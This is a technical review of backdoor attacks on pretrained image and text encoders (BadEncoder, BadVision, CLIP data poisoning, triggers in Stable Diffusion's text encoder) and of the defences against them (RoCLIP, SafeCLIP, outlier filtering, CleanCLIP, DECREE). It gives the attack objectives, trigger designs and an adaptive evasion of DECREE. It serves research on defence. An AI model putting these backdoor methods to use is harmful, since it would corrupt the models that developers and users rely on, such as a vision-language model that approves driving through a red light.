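Developers often download an image encoder, freeze its weights and train a smaller model, such as a classifier, on top of it. This saves them from pretraining their own encoder, but a backdoor in the downloaded one can reach the new model even if that model's own training data was clean and correctly labelled.

Suppose that an encoder produces embeddings with only two numbers, and that it places photos of trucks near (1, 0) and photos of cats near (0, 1). A developer trains a linear classifier on clean photos and ends up with

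$$s = 4z_1 - 4z_2, \qquad p(\text{truck}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two numbers. A truck photo has s = 4 and gets a 98% probability of being a truck, while a cat photo has s = −4 and gets 2%. Now suppose that someone had backdoored the encoder so that any picture with a white square in the corner gets the embedding (0.96, 0.28). A cat photo with the square has s = 4 × (0.96 − 0.28) = 2.72, so the classifier gives it a 94% probability of being a truck. None of the developer's photos contained a white square. The classifier correctly learned that the area around (1, 0) means "truck", and the encoder places every picture with the square in that area.

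The attacker chooses which embeddings the encoder gives to images containing the trigger, but the developer's data determines which label those embeddings get. A backdoor can therefore work perfectly in the encoder and still produce a label that the attacker didn't want.

### Several classifiers from one tampered encoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, started from a finished, clean encoder f and adjusted its weights to produce a backdoored version f′. Their attacker is either the company that trained the encoder or someone who downloads it, alters it and republishes it. This attacker never touches the later classifier or its training data, but does need some unlabelled pictures and at least one reference image, which is an ordinary photo of the target class. For traffic signs, it could be a picture of a stop sign from the web. With one trigger e and one reference image r, the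 quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} s\big(f'(x\oplus e), f'(r)\big) \;-\; \lambda_1\, s\big(f'(r), f(r)\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} s\big(f'(x), f(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of unlabelled pictures, s is cosine similarity, and both weights λ were 1 by default. The first sum gives every picture with the trigger an embedding like that of the reference image. The middle term keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it, so that a later classifier will probably still label it correctly. The last sum keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures the same, which preserves accuracy.

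All three parts were necessary. In an experiment with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of test pictures with all three parts and on 59.2% without the middle part. Without the last part, the classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 76% to 50%, and the attack failed because the classifier no longer recognised the reference image.

Jia and colleagues tested encoders they trained themselves and two public ones. In most tests, they froze the encoder and trained a small neural network as a classifier on clean labelled pictures. For test pictures containing the trigger, the table gives the share that the classifier put in the target class, first with a clean encoder and then with a backdoored one.

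| Encoder and classifier | Traffic signs | House numbers | Everyday objects (STL-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10, trained classifier | 2.8% → 98.6% | 37.5% → 99.1% | 10.4% → 99.7% |
| Google's encoder for ImageNet, trained classifier | 5.5% → 98.9% | 32.3% → 99.9% | 10.2% → 99.99% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, trained classifier | 5.4% → 99.3% | 20.8% → 99.99% | 10.0% → 99.8% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, zero-shot | 2.0% → 99.8% | 53.6% → 100% | 10.1% → 99.96% |

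The zero-shot result on house numbers means little because CLIP's ordinary accuracy on them was only 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The other results are strong, although the trigger was an easily visible white square that covered about a tenth of the small pictures and 5% of the larger ones.

One encoder can also carry backdoors for several tasks. Jia and colleagues gave an encoder three triggers, each aimed at a different task, using squares of different colours in different positions. The attack succeeded on 93.4% of traffic signs and on 100% of both house numbers and STL-10 objects. Three triggers aimed at three classes within STL-10 each succeeded at least 99.7% of the time.

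Ordinary accuracy gives a user little reason to suspect a backdoor, since it mostly stayed within one percentage point of the clean encoder's. For the CIFAR-10 encoder, accuracy on house numbers rose from 58.5% to about 69%, so a user comparing the two encoders on that task would have chosen the backdoored one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to produce better features for that noisy dataset.

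The attack depends heavily on the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photos from the web and got success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The downstream classifier misclassified the second and third photos, so it usually gave pictures with the trigger a label other than truck. About a tenth of the test pictures are real trucks, so a rate of 0.2% means that the white-square trigger made the classifier mislabel nearly all of those too. Using all three photos together raised the rate to 99.2%. An attacker who can't see the downstream classifier can therefore reduce the risk of failure by using several reference images.

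The choice of unlabelled pictures matters less. When Jia and colleagues replaced them with 10,000 photos of food, which look nothing like the encoder's training data, the attack still succeeded on 85% to 98% of pictures, depending on the task.

### Vision-language models that describe another picture

Vision-language models reuse encoders in the same way. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two widely used open models, each keep a pretrained image encoder frozen while their other parts learn to pass its output to a language model. This output is much harder for an attacker to control than the embedding a classifier uses. A classifier typically takes about 512 numbers as input, while a vision-language model may take more than 40,000, which carry details such as colours, positions and background.

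*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduced BadVision, which makes a language model process any picture with the trigger as if it were one chosen target picture. The trigger is a single faint noise pattern that changes no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The attacker first leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for the pattern that moves any picture's embedding as close as possible to the target's. The attacker then fixes the pattern and fine-tunes the encoder until pictures with the noise match the target closely and ordinary pictures keep their old embeddings. Another term in the loss makes the encoder harder to identify as backdoored.

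Optimising the trigger matters because the encoder's weights then need to change less. In an ablation on CLIP, fine-tuning with an unoptimised trigger gave triggered images an average similarity of 0.66 to the target, compared with 0.81 for an optimised trigger. The complete attack reached 0.85, up from 0.29 in the clean encoder.

Liu and Zhang attacked two encoders, CLIP ViT-L-336px and EVA ViT-G/14, using 5,000 unlabelled photos. They tested the first inside LLaVA-1.5 and the second inside MiniGPT-4, and counted an attack as successful if the model's caption mentioned the main subject of the target picture. Across 10,000 pictures from five datasets, the success rate was 100% for LLaVA and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4. The CLIP backdoor also worked in a larger version of LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, without further backdoor training.

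They also measured how well the models understood pictures on eight benchmarks. Three score captions with CIDEr, which compares them with captions people wrote. Two measure accuracy on questions about a picture. The other three are versions of POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture. POPE's F1 score drops both when a model misses objects and when it reports objects that aren't there. The next table shows six of the eight benchmarks, with only one version of POPE because all three gave similar results. Each cell lists the scores of the original model, the tampered model on normal pictures, and the tampered model on pictures with the trigger, in that order.

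| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | MiniGPT-4 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 / 86.6 / 1.6 | 74.0 / 70.0 / 5.2 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 / 67.1 / 0.6 | 58.7 / 55.3 / 4.4 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 / 79.3 / 1.8 | 57.1 / 50.2 / 6.0 |
| GQA questions | 62.3 / 61.7 / 34.4 | 31.7 / 37.2 / 27.0 |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 / 78.4 / 35.1 | 26.8 / 29.0 / 25.6 |
| POPE, adversarial version | 83.7 / 83.6 / 1.2 | 73.3 / 72.1 / 59.6 |

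Captions of pictures with the trigger had almost nothing to do with what was in them. LLaVA's answers to questions also got much worse, even though many of the questions were yes-or-no and a model can get those right by guessing. Its POPE score of 1.2 means it almost never correctly confirmed that an object was in the picture. That makes sense if the encoder was in effect giving it the features of a different picture, which would contain few of the objects in the questions. MiniGPT-4 was already weak at answering questions, and the trigger changed its scores much less.

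Liu and Zhang report that the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6% in LLaVA, but this figure doesn't match their benchmark scores. A plain average over the eight benchmarks gives a drop of about 86% for LLaVA and about 45% for MiniGPT-4.

The wrong answers are fluent and consistent with each other, since the language model works normally on misleading input. In one example, the user shows LLaVA a street scene with a red traffic light and asks whether to keep driving. With a clean encoder, LLaVA answered that the car must slow down. With the tampered encoder and the trigger, it answered that the driver could continue because the road was tree-lined and safe. Liu and Zhang also made a version with no target picture, which only pushes triggered pictures away from their normal embeddings. This version took two hours to create and cut LLaVA's scores on five benchmarks to between 0.3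 and 2.4.

Part of the effect doesn't require tampering with the encoder. Similar noise, optimised against the clean CLIP encoder, made 10% to 53% of LLaVA's captions mention the target's subject, depending on the dataset. But the same attack hardly changed LLaVA's benchmark scores: on VizWiz, where the 53% comes from, the caption score fell only from 83.2 to 81.0. These results are hard to reconcile, so the caption counts deserve some caution.

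Liu and Zhang acknowledge that BadVision can also fail in practice, because websites often resize or otherwise process uploaded pictures, which can destroy the faint noise before the pictures reach a model.

BadEncoder was harder to transfer to this setting. When Liu and Zhang adapted it, it succeeded on about 99% of pictures with MiniGPT-4's encoder but on only about 2% with LLaVA's. It also reduced LLaVA's COCO caption score on normal pictures from 91.2 to 3.5. Liu and Zhang suggest that LLaVA's CLIP encoder, the smaller of the two, couldn't learn the backdoor and keep its normal abilities at the same time. Since BadVision managed both with the same encoder, the trigger and training method must matter too.

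### Evidence from poisoned data alone

BadEncoder and BadVision work only if the attacker can change an encoder's weights and get people to use the modified encoder. There is less evidence about what models built on an encoder inherit when the attacker can only add training data, and nearly all of that evidence concerns classifiers.

There is fairly good evidence that classifiers inherit the attack from a poisoned encoder. The attacks on encoders trained without labels were all tested on classifiers that someone other than the attacker trained on clean pictures, so the classifier inherited the attack in every successful case. CorruptEncoder gives the broadest test, since its trigger carried over to four downstream tasks. But these encoders were trained on small datasets, and the classifiers were linear.

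Liu and Zhang tested whether poisoned data could produce the control that BadVision needs. They used Carlini and Terzis's attack and the later BadCLIP attack on two CLIP encoders, then measured how similar pictures with the trigger became to a chosen target picture. On COCO pictures, the two attacks raised the average similarity from 0.120 to 0.126 and 0.127 in one encoder, and from 0.232 to 0.265 and 0.244 in the other. They argue that a caption contains too little detail to make the encoder match a picture to one particular image, and that an attacker who only adds data can't predict exactly how the encoder will represent pictures with the trigger.

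This result is convincing for copying a specific picture, but data poisoning usually aims to link a trigger with a word or a class. A vision-language model built on such an encoder might still mention a banana whenever it received a picture with the patch, without describing any particular banana photo. Liu and Zhang did not connect the two poisoned encoders to a language model, so they did not test this. The outcome is also hard to predict because CLIP's training compares only the final embedding with the caption, while a vision-language model uses the more detailed output for separate parts of the picture, where the backdoor may be weaker.

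### When zero-shot classification fails and a linear probe doesn't

Even a classifier built on a poisoned encoder doesn't always inherit the backdoor. Some of Carlini and Terzis's backdoored CLIP models gave the attacker's label in zero-shot use but not under a linear probe. They did not find this gap with targeted poisoning, and they left its cause as an open question.

The geometry may explain this. Suppose the embeddings in the truck example have a third number, which is 0 for every clean photo. Clean truck photos are now at (1, 0, 0) and clean cat photos at (0, 1, 0). Poisoning has moved pictures with the patch to (0, 0.28, 0.96), where no clean photo lies, and the sentence "a photo of a truck" to (0.6, 0, 0.8). The sentence "a photo of a cat" is at (0, 1, 0).

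| Picture | Similarity to the "truck" sentence | Similarity to the "cat" sentence | Zero-shot label | Linear probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | 0.60 | 0 | truck | truck (98%) |
| Clean cat | 0 | 1.00 | cat | cat (98%) |
| Any picture with the patch | 0.77 | 0.28 | truck | cat (75%) |

The zero-shot classifier gives the attacker's label because the patch and the sentence ended up close together. The probe learns only from clean photos, whose third number is always 0, so training gives that number no weight. It therefore bases its answer on the small remainder in the other two numbers, which happens to favour cats.

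This account fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that patched pictures lay far from photos of real bananas in embedding space. Neither they nor Carlini and Terzis tested it directly, and it doesn't by itself explain why targeted poisoning shows no such gap. But it suggests why BadEncoder works with both kinds of classifier. BadEncoder's reference image ties the trigger to a region where real photos of the target class lie, and both the sentence embeddings and a trained classifier already associate that region with the class.

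### When the new task has no such class

A backdoor aimed at trucks could also carry over to a classifier that has no "truck" label. Suppose another developer uses the encoder from the first example to tell cats at (0, 1) from dogs at (0.28, 0.96). A linear classifier that splits the two down the middle puts a picture with the trigger, at (0.96, 0.28), on the dog side. The picture scores more than six times as high for "dog" as a real dog does, because it lies far beyond any dog photo in the direction that separates dogs from cats. The trigger would still control the classifier's answer, but the attacker would not have chosen it.

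Jia and colleagues checked that ordinary accuracy survived on tasks they had not targeted, but did not report what the trigger did there. The closest evidence is that when their classifier misread the truck photos, the trigger led to a label other than truck nearly every time. Similarly, most of the errors from Saha and colleagues' patch for Rottweilers were labels for other dog breeds. A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so it can describe whatever target the attacker chose.

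### Fine-tuning the encoder

Some developers fine-tune the encoder on their own data. If that data doesn't contain the trigger, the training doesn't directly correct the encoder's response to it. The backdoor can fade only as a side effect of other changes to the weights, so its survival should depend on how much the developer trains the encoder.

Jia and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning of the encoder. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned their tampered CLIP encoder for three passes over 30,000 clean Flickr pictures, and the attack still succeeded on about 94% of pictures, though the average similarity to the target fell from 0.85 to 0.79. This is a fairly light test, and a developer with more data or a higher learning rate might remove more of the backdoor.

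Yao and colleagues give some evidence on models poisoned only through their training data. They fine-tuned their poisoned CLIP models for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs with CleanCLIP, a method designed to weaken backdoors. On Conceptual Captions, targeted poisoning still worked on 18 of 24 photos, compared with 23 before. The trigger word "zx" still returned a boat as the first result in 90.7% of searches, down from 92.7%, and the trigger sentence did so in 86.6%, down from 98.7%. On YFCC, the rate for the trigger sentence fell further, from 79.1% to 56.5%. Attacks that survived CleanCLIP would probably also survive much of the ordinary fine-tuning that developers do.

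### Text encoders inside image generators

A text-to-image generator can inherit a backdoor from its text encoder. A latent diffusion model receives the caption only as vectors from this encoder. If the encoder turns a harmless prompt into the vectors for a different prompt, the model draws what the different prompt describes, even though nobody has altered the part that makes the image.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) showed this in *Rickrolling the Artist* by tampering with the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned the encoder so that a prompt containing the trigger produced the vectors that a clean copy gives for the attacker's prompt, while ordinary prompts kept their usual vectors. The trigger can be a single character, such as an emoji or a foreign letter that looks like a Latin one. A user who copies a prompt from a website is unlikely to notice such a letter.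 The trigger can replace the whole description or only add an attribute such as a style. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes. Like BadEncoder, this attack changes the encoder's weights, so the victim must use the altered encoder for it to work.

Yao and colleagues ran a small test with text encoders that they had poisoned only through training data. They used CLIPDraw, which has no trained image generator and instead adjusts the strokes of a drawing until CLIP rates the drawing as a good match for the prompt. They generated images for a prompt about a cat and measured the images' similarity to "cat" and to "boat", the attacker's target. The last column converts the two similarities into a probability for "boat".

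| CLIP model | Trigger sentence in the prompt | Similarity to "boat" | Probability of "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no | 24.03 | 19.8% |
| Targeted poisoning | no | 23.52 | 16.0% |
| Clean | yes | 22.79 | 13.6% |
| Backdoored | yes | 28.26 | 100% |

Yao and colleagues write that the poisoned model's images are more similar to "boat", but in their results for the model with targeted poisoning, both the similarity and the probability fell slightly. A change in either direction would be hard to interpret, because that attack relabels a single photo, which should not affect how the model draws cats. They describe the attack's influence on image generation as localized.

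The results from the backdoored model support their claim. With the trigger sentence in the prompt, the similarity to "boat" was far higher than for the clean model, and the similarity to "cat" fell to 21.33. So poisoned captions can change what a CLIP-guided drawing program produces. But the comparison covers only one prompt and one target. CLIPDraw also uses CLIP very differently from a diffusion model, which is trained to interpret the vectors of one text encoder. The experiment didn't include a diffusion model whose text encoder was poisoned through its training data.

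## Can a poisoned encoder be detected and repaired?

Defenders can intervene during training, remove suspicious samples and train again, or work on the finished encoder. Their options depend on whether they have the training data and whether they have any other data they trust. Most published defences are for CLIP-style models.

### Matching pictures with other captions

A false caption does its damage by repeatedly pulling the picture towards it during training. Yang and colleagues designed RoCLIP to interrupt this pull. It keeps a changing pool of caption embeddings, about 2% as many as there are captions in the dataset. In every third pass over the data, it ignores each picture's own caption and uses the nearest one in the pool instead:

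$$z^T_{nn(j)} = \arg\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}} \lVert z^I_j - p \rVert_2$$

Here $z^I_j$ is the embedding of picture j and $\mathcal{P}$ is the pool. A photo of a deer whose poisoned captions mention trucks is usually matched with a caption about something other than trucks. The remaining passes use the ordinary CLIP loss on augmented pictures and captions.

Yang and colleagues trained on 1 million image-caption pairs and attacked 16 photos, with 50 poison samples for each. Fifteen of the 16 attacks succeeded without a defence, and two succeeded with the RoCLIP defence. RoCLIP also reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. It made linear probes up to 10 percentage points more accurate, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a large loss for an already weak model.

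Augmenting the pictures and captions provides much of the protection. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs, augmentation alone cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and of the backdoor from 42.3% to 0.3%. It also raised the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-10 from 62.1% to 72.9%. Adding the caption pool reduced the success rate of both attacks to 0% but lowered the probe's accuracy to 67.1%.

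Heavier poisoning requires more frequent re-matching, which reduces accuracy more. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data, they re-matched in every second pass and held the attack's success rate to 12.5%.

### Training only on pairs that seem safe

The same three researchers tried to avoid this loss of accuracy with SafeCLIP, which Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, describe. SafeCLIP delays joining pictures to captions until it has a rough idea of which pairs fit:

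1. For five passes, it trains the image encoder on pictures alone and the text encoder on captions alone. A poisoned dog photo ends up near other dogs, and its false caption ends up near other captions about basketball.
2. For one pass, it applies the CLIP loss to all pairs at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate, which loosely aligns the two encoders.
3. It measures the similarity of each picture to its caption and fits two bell curves to the results. A pair counts as safe if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the curve with the higher similarity.
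4. It trains on the safe pairs with the CLIP loss, and on the pictures and captions of the other pairs separately. After each pass, it scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

The order of these steps matters. When Bansal and colleagues added picture-only and caption-only losses to ordinary CLIP training from the start, a patch backdoor still worked on 90.7% of images. In step 2, one slow pass worked better than none or two. With one, 0.09% of the poison samples entered the first safe set. With none, 12.3% did, because the encoders had not yet learned which pictures go with which words. With two, 6.8% did, because the model had begun to learn the poison.

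In a dataset of 1 million pairs, the first safe set held 11.4% of the data, or 114,000 pairs. Its poisoning rate was 0.000375%, down from 0.05%, which is equivalent to less than one poisoned pair in the set.

On Conceptual Captions, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%, and that of four kinds of backdoor from between 58% and 100% to 0.3% or less. Averaged over ten test datasets, SafeCLIP's accuracy was slightly higher than that of an undefended model. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for the undefended model and 5.8% for RoCLIP with re-matching in every second pass. The comparison is a little unfair to RoCLIP, which had half as many passes, but Yang and colleagues stopped early because more passes would have made the attacks on it more successful.

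SafeCLIP adds about 30% to the training time. It also has trouble with high poison rates. At 0.5%, its warm-up no longer separated most of the poisoned samples from the clean pairs.

### Finding poison by its neighbours

A defender can also train an encoder on the suspect data, use it to find the poison, and then train a new encoder on the remaining data. Huang and colleagues found that poison samples are easy to spot in a backdoored model's embedding space because they lie far from the clean samples.

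Their test takes a random batch of 2,048 pairs and, for each picture, measures the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour among the batch's pictures and captions. A refinement called the simplified local outlier factor compares this distance with the same distance for each of those neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{NN}_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

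Here q is the picture being tested, $\text{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its k nearest neighbours, and k-dist is the distance to the k-th nearest one. If q's 16th neighbour is 0.9 away, while each of its neighbours has a 16th neighbour 0.5 away, the score is 1.8. An ordinary picture scores about 1. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) refines this score by adjusting each ratio for the local shape of the data, and gives nearly the same results.

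The method can work even though poison samples with the same trigger have similar embeddings and would be close neighbours in the same batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only about one batch in five contains any poison. A lone poison sample is then compared only with clean pictures and captions, which are far away from it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because detection remained almost perfect at a poisoning rate of 5%. At that rate, a batch contains about 100 poison samples, far more than the 16 neighbours the test uses. The poison samples must therefore also be farther from one another than clean pictures are from their neighbours. At 10%, detection with the SLOF score failed, but using 256 neighbours restored it.

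Huang and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the SLOF score's AUC was between 97.1% and 99.96% on every attack, while that of SafeCLIP's selection step ranged from 46% to 86%. Detectors built for supervised classifiers were also less reliable than SLOF. One did well on most triggers but had an AUC of only 48.7% on the label-consistent attack, in which the captions are genuine.

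The SLOF score did worse with a vision transformer, reaching 96.4% on the plain patch, 88.4% on the blended trigger and 71.5% on the label-consistent attack. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training whatever encoder the developer wants. This is sensible, but it would miss a trigger that a transformer learns and a ResNet-50 doesn't.

To test the filter as a defence, they removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. They also ran RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on the same poisoned data. The table gives attack success rates for zero-shot classification, with accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures in the last row.

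| Attack on a ResNet-50 | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filter and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false caption | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, original caption | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Blended pattern | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| WaNet warping | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Photo filter as trigger | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
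| Targeted poisoning, one photo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Clean accuracy | 16.2–17.1% | 12.2–15.2% | 16.7–17.6% | 15.8–16.7% |

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP did much worse here than in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who reported that SafeCLIP cut the blended trigger's success rate to 0.3% on data from the same source. Huang and colleagues poisoned a smaller share of the data for that trigger, so a heavier attack doesn't explain the difference. They also ran the comparison in which their own method did best. Still, a defence that drops from near-perfect to roughly 50% when another group tests it isn't reliable enough to use without testing. The targeted poisoning row is weaker evidence because it covers a single photo.

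Filtering can stop an attack without catching every poison sample. A 10% cut made the label-consistent attack fail completely, even though it must have left more than 80 of the roughly 1,600 poison samples in the data. Catching 95% of them would have meant discarding 11.5% of the clean pairs.

The scan takes 15 minutes on four graphics cards for Conceptual Captions, excluding the time to train the first model. Training the clean model takes about as long as training the first, so the defence roughly doubles training time. That is tolerable for 3 million pairs but much less so for billions.

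### What the detector found in ordinary web data

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison. Many of the pictures with the highest scores were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which websites had put in place of deleted pictures while the original captions stayed in the dataset. This helps explain why removing a tenth of the data barely affected accuracy.

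With this scan, they also found the 798 birthday-cake pictures that seem to act as an accidental backdoor. As a control, they ran the same search twice with "great white shark" as the target and reached 45.4% and 13.1%, well below the cake pattern's 92.4%. But they started the cake search from a picture of a birthday cake and the shark searches from random values, so the gap probably overstates how unusual the cake is. Starting the shark searches from a photo of a shark would have been a fairer test.

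Several other defences assume that the defender has a small clean subset of the training data. But a random sample of 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions would contain about 30 of the cake pictures, so training further on that sample would keep teaching the model the same link.

### Encoders trained without captions

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP can't protect an encoder trained on pictures alone, since both target false matches between pictures and captions. Patch search looks for the trigger instead. It pastes a suspicious piece of one training picture onto others and checks whether their embeddings move to the same place, which an ordinary piece of background shouldn't cause. This suits triggers like the patch of Saha and colleagues, but not a pattern spread over the whole picture, like CTRL's, because there is no single piece to find.

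Saha and colleagues themselves proposed distillation, in which a new encoder is trained to imitate the backdoored one on clean pictures. If none of those pictures contain the trigger, the new encoder is not trained on the old one's response to it. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, but does need a set of trusted pictures and another round of training.

### Fine-tuning with clean data

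Someone who has downloaded a CLIP-style model usually can't retrain it. Bansal and colleagues developed CleanCLIP for this case. It fine-tunes the model on clean pairs with a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

The first term is the ordinary CLIP loss. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$, matches each picture with an augmented copy of itself and each caption with an altered copy of itself. The weights λ set the balance between the two and were both 1 by default. Comparing pictures with each other is meant to make the model recognise a patched picture by its content, which should weaken the link between patch and word.

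The models were poisoned with 1,500 samples in Conceptual Captions, then fine-tuned for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs. The first four columns of numbers are attack success rates.

| Fine-tuning | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Original caption | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 18.3–19.3% |
| CLIP loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | 17.8–18.5% |
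| Self-matching only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11.1–13.4% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18.1–19.0% |

Ordinary further training may not remove a backdoor. In the second row, ten passes over clean pairs hardly weakened it. Self-matching removed it but also damaged the alignment between pictures and text that zero-shot classification needs. Combining the two preserved accuracy but left some of the backdoor in place.

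A backdoor that succeeds 10% of the time still works for an attacker who can try several pictures. The result also depends on having enough clean data. With only 10,000 clean pairs, the patch, which is the easiest trigger for a person to spot, still worked on 53% of images, while the blended and warped triggers were nearly gone. When the clean pairs came from another dataset, accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%.

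After CleanCLIP, an attack with 1,500 poison samples still succeeded 24.7% of the time with 500,000 training pairs, but only 7.7% with 3 million. Later work found more generally that CleanCLIP's success depends on how the developer pretrained the model. Bansal and colleagues also tested OpenAI's CLIP, which they had backdoored by fine-tuning. CleanCLIP lowered the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. A backdoor added by brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one learned during pretraining.

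Labelled data works better than captions. Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures reduced every attack's success rate to 0.2% or less and raised accuracy to about 41%. With 5,000 pictures, the patch, blended and warped triggers already had a 0% success rate, but accuracy was only about 12%, lower than before fine-tuning. The resulting model is a classifier for a fixed set of labels, so it doesn't suit someone who wants CLIP for its flexibility. Training on clean pictures also does not always remove a backdoor. The tampered encoder that Liu and Zhang built for vision-language models kept its backdoor through a different kind of fine-tuning.

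Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, tried to choose the fine-tuning data more carefully. Their method, EftCLIP, uses the poisoned CLIP model to list the objects in a picture, then passes the list to a segmentation model, which marks out the objects it can find. If the list includes an umbrella that the segmentation model doesn't find, "umbrella" becomes a suspect label. EftCLIP then builds a clean fine-tuning set with extra pictures of the suspect labels.

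Hossain and colleagues report that this step detected the trigger in 87% to 90% of backdoor samples, in tests with 500 or 1,000 of them. The method usefully identifies the label an attacker targeted, which none of the other repair methods does. Its claimed efficiency is less clear. For their model poisoned on 3 million pairs, they fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs for ten passes, exactly as CleanCLIP does, so any gain there would have to come from a better result rather than less training. The method also depends on the accuracy of the segmentation model. An object that CLIP recognises but the segmentation model misses would look like a backdoor.

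### Inspecting an encoder without its training data

Before trying to repair a downloaded encoder, a developer can check whether it is safe by training a classifier on top of it and scanning the classifier with existing tools. Feng and colleagues showed why this is unreliable. They backdoored an encoder so that it treated images with the trigger as the digit "one". An established scanner flagged a classifier of house numbers built on this encoder, but not classifiers of everyday objects or traffic signs, which have no class for that digit.

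Their own tool, DECREE, scans the encoder directly. It uses the fact that a successful trigger gives very different pictures nearly the same embedding. The tool searches for the smallest pattern that has this effect:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{average similarity of } f\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t\big) \text{ across pictures } x \ge 0.99$$

The mask m sets how much of each pixel the pattern t replaces, and f is the encoder. For every encoder, some pattern gives all pictures similar embeddings, since covering the whole picture makes all pictures identical. The pattern has to cover much of the picture in a clean encoder, but a small one is enough in a backdoored encoder because the attacker has already trained it to give pictures containing the trigger similar embeddings. DECREE flags an encoder if the pattern's size is less than a tenth of the largest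 possible.

Feng and colleagues tested their detector on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored. It missed three backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, and the detector worked even with images from a different dataset than the one used in pretraining.

These numbers are excellent, but most of the backdoors were of one type. In 297 of the 333 encoders, the attacker had tied the trigger to a reference picture, as BadEncoder does. The other 36 had learned it from false captions, as in Carlini and Terzis's attack, and all three misses were among them. A caption attack targets several sentences instead of one picture, so the embeddings cluster less tightly. Feng and colleagues also tested only encoders in which the attack clearly worked. They acknowledge that DECREE may fail on triggers that cover the whole picture and on stealthier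 attacks. Those include much of what an attacker can do to unlabelled data, so a clean result from DECREE is better evidence that the weights weren't tampered with than that the data wasn't poisoned.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the tests so far used attacks that predate the defence. Four groups of experiments also tried an attacker who adapts to it.

| Defence | Largest training data behind its tests | What the informed attacker did | Result |
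|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | 1 million pairs | Used false labels that resemble the true one, such as cat for dog (100,000 pairs) | Yang and colleagues report that the defence held |
| SafeCLIP | 3 million pairs | Put a patch on pictures of one class and left fitting captions (1 million pairs) | 0% success under a linear probe |
| Neighbourhood test | 12 million pairs | Controlled training and penalised isolated poison samples (2.3 million pairs) | Detection as good as before |
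| DECREE | 400 million pairs, for OpenAI's CLIP | Controlled training and spread out the embeddings of pictures with the trigger (CIFAR-10, 50,000 images) | Evaded detection, with success down from 99.9% to 69.9% |

Each attacker made one fairly obvious change, so these were weak tests of the defenses. Only DECREE was clearly defeated. Feng and colleagues present the attack's lower success rate as a sign of robustness, but a backdoor that works seven times in ten and passes inspection still seems very useful to an attacker.

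The neighbourhood test was tried against an attacker who could change the training objective as well as add data. The attacker's attempt to evade the test failed because random batches give each poison sample different neighbours. An attacker limited to adding data would need another method, such as using several triggers at once. Huang and colleagues' three-trigger attack lowered the detection AUC for a transformer to about 86%, although it wasn't designed to evade detection.

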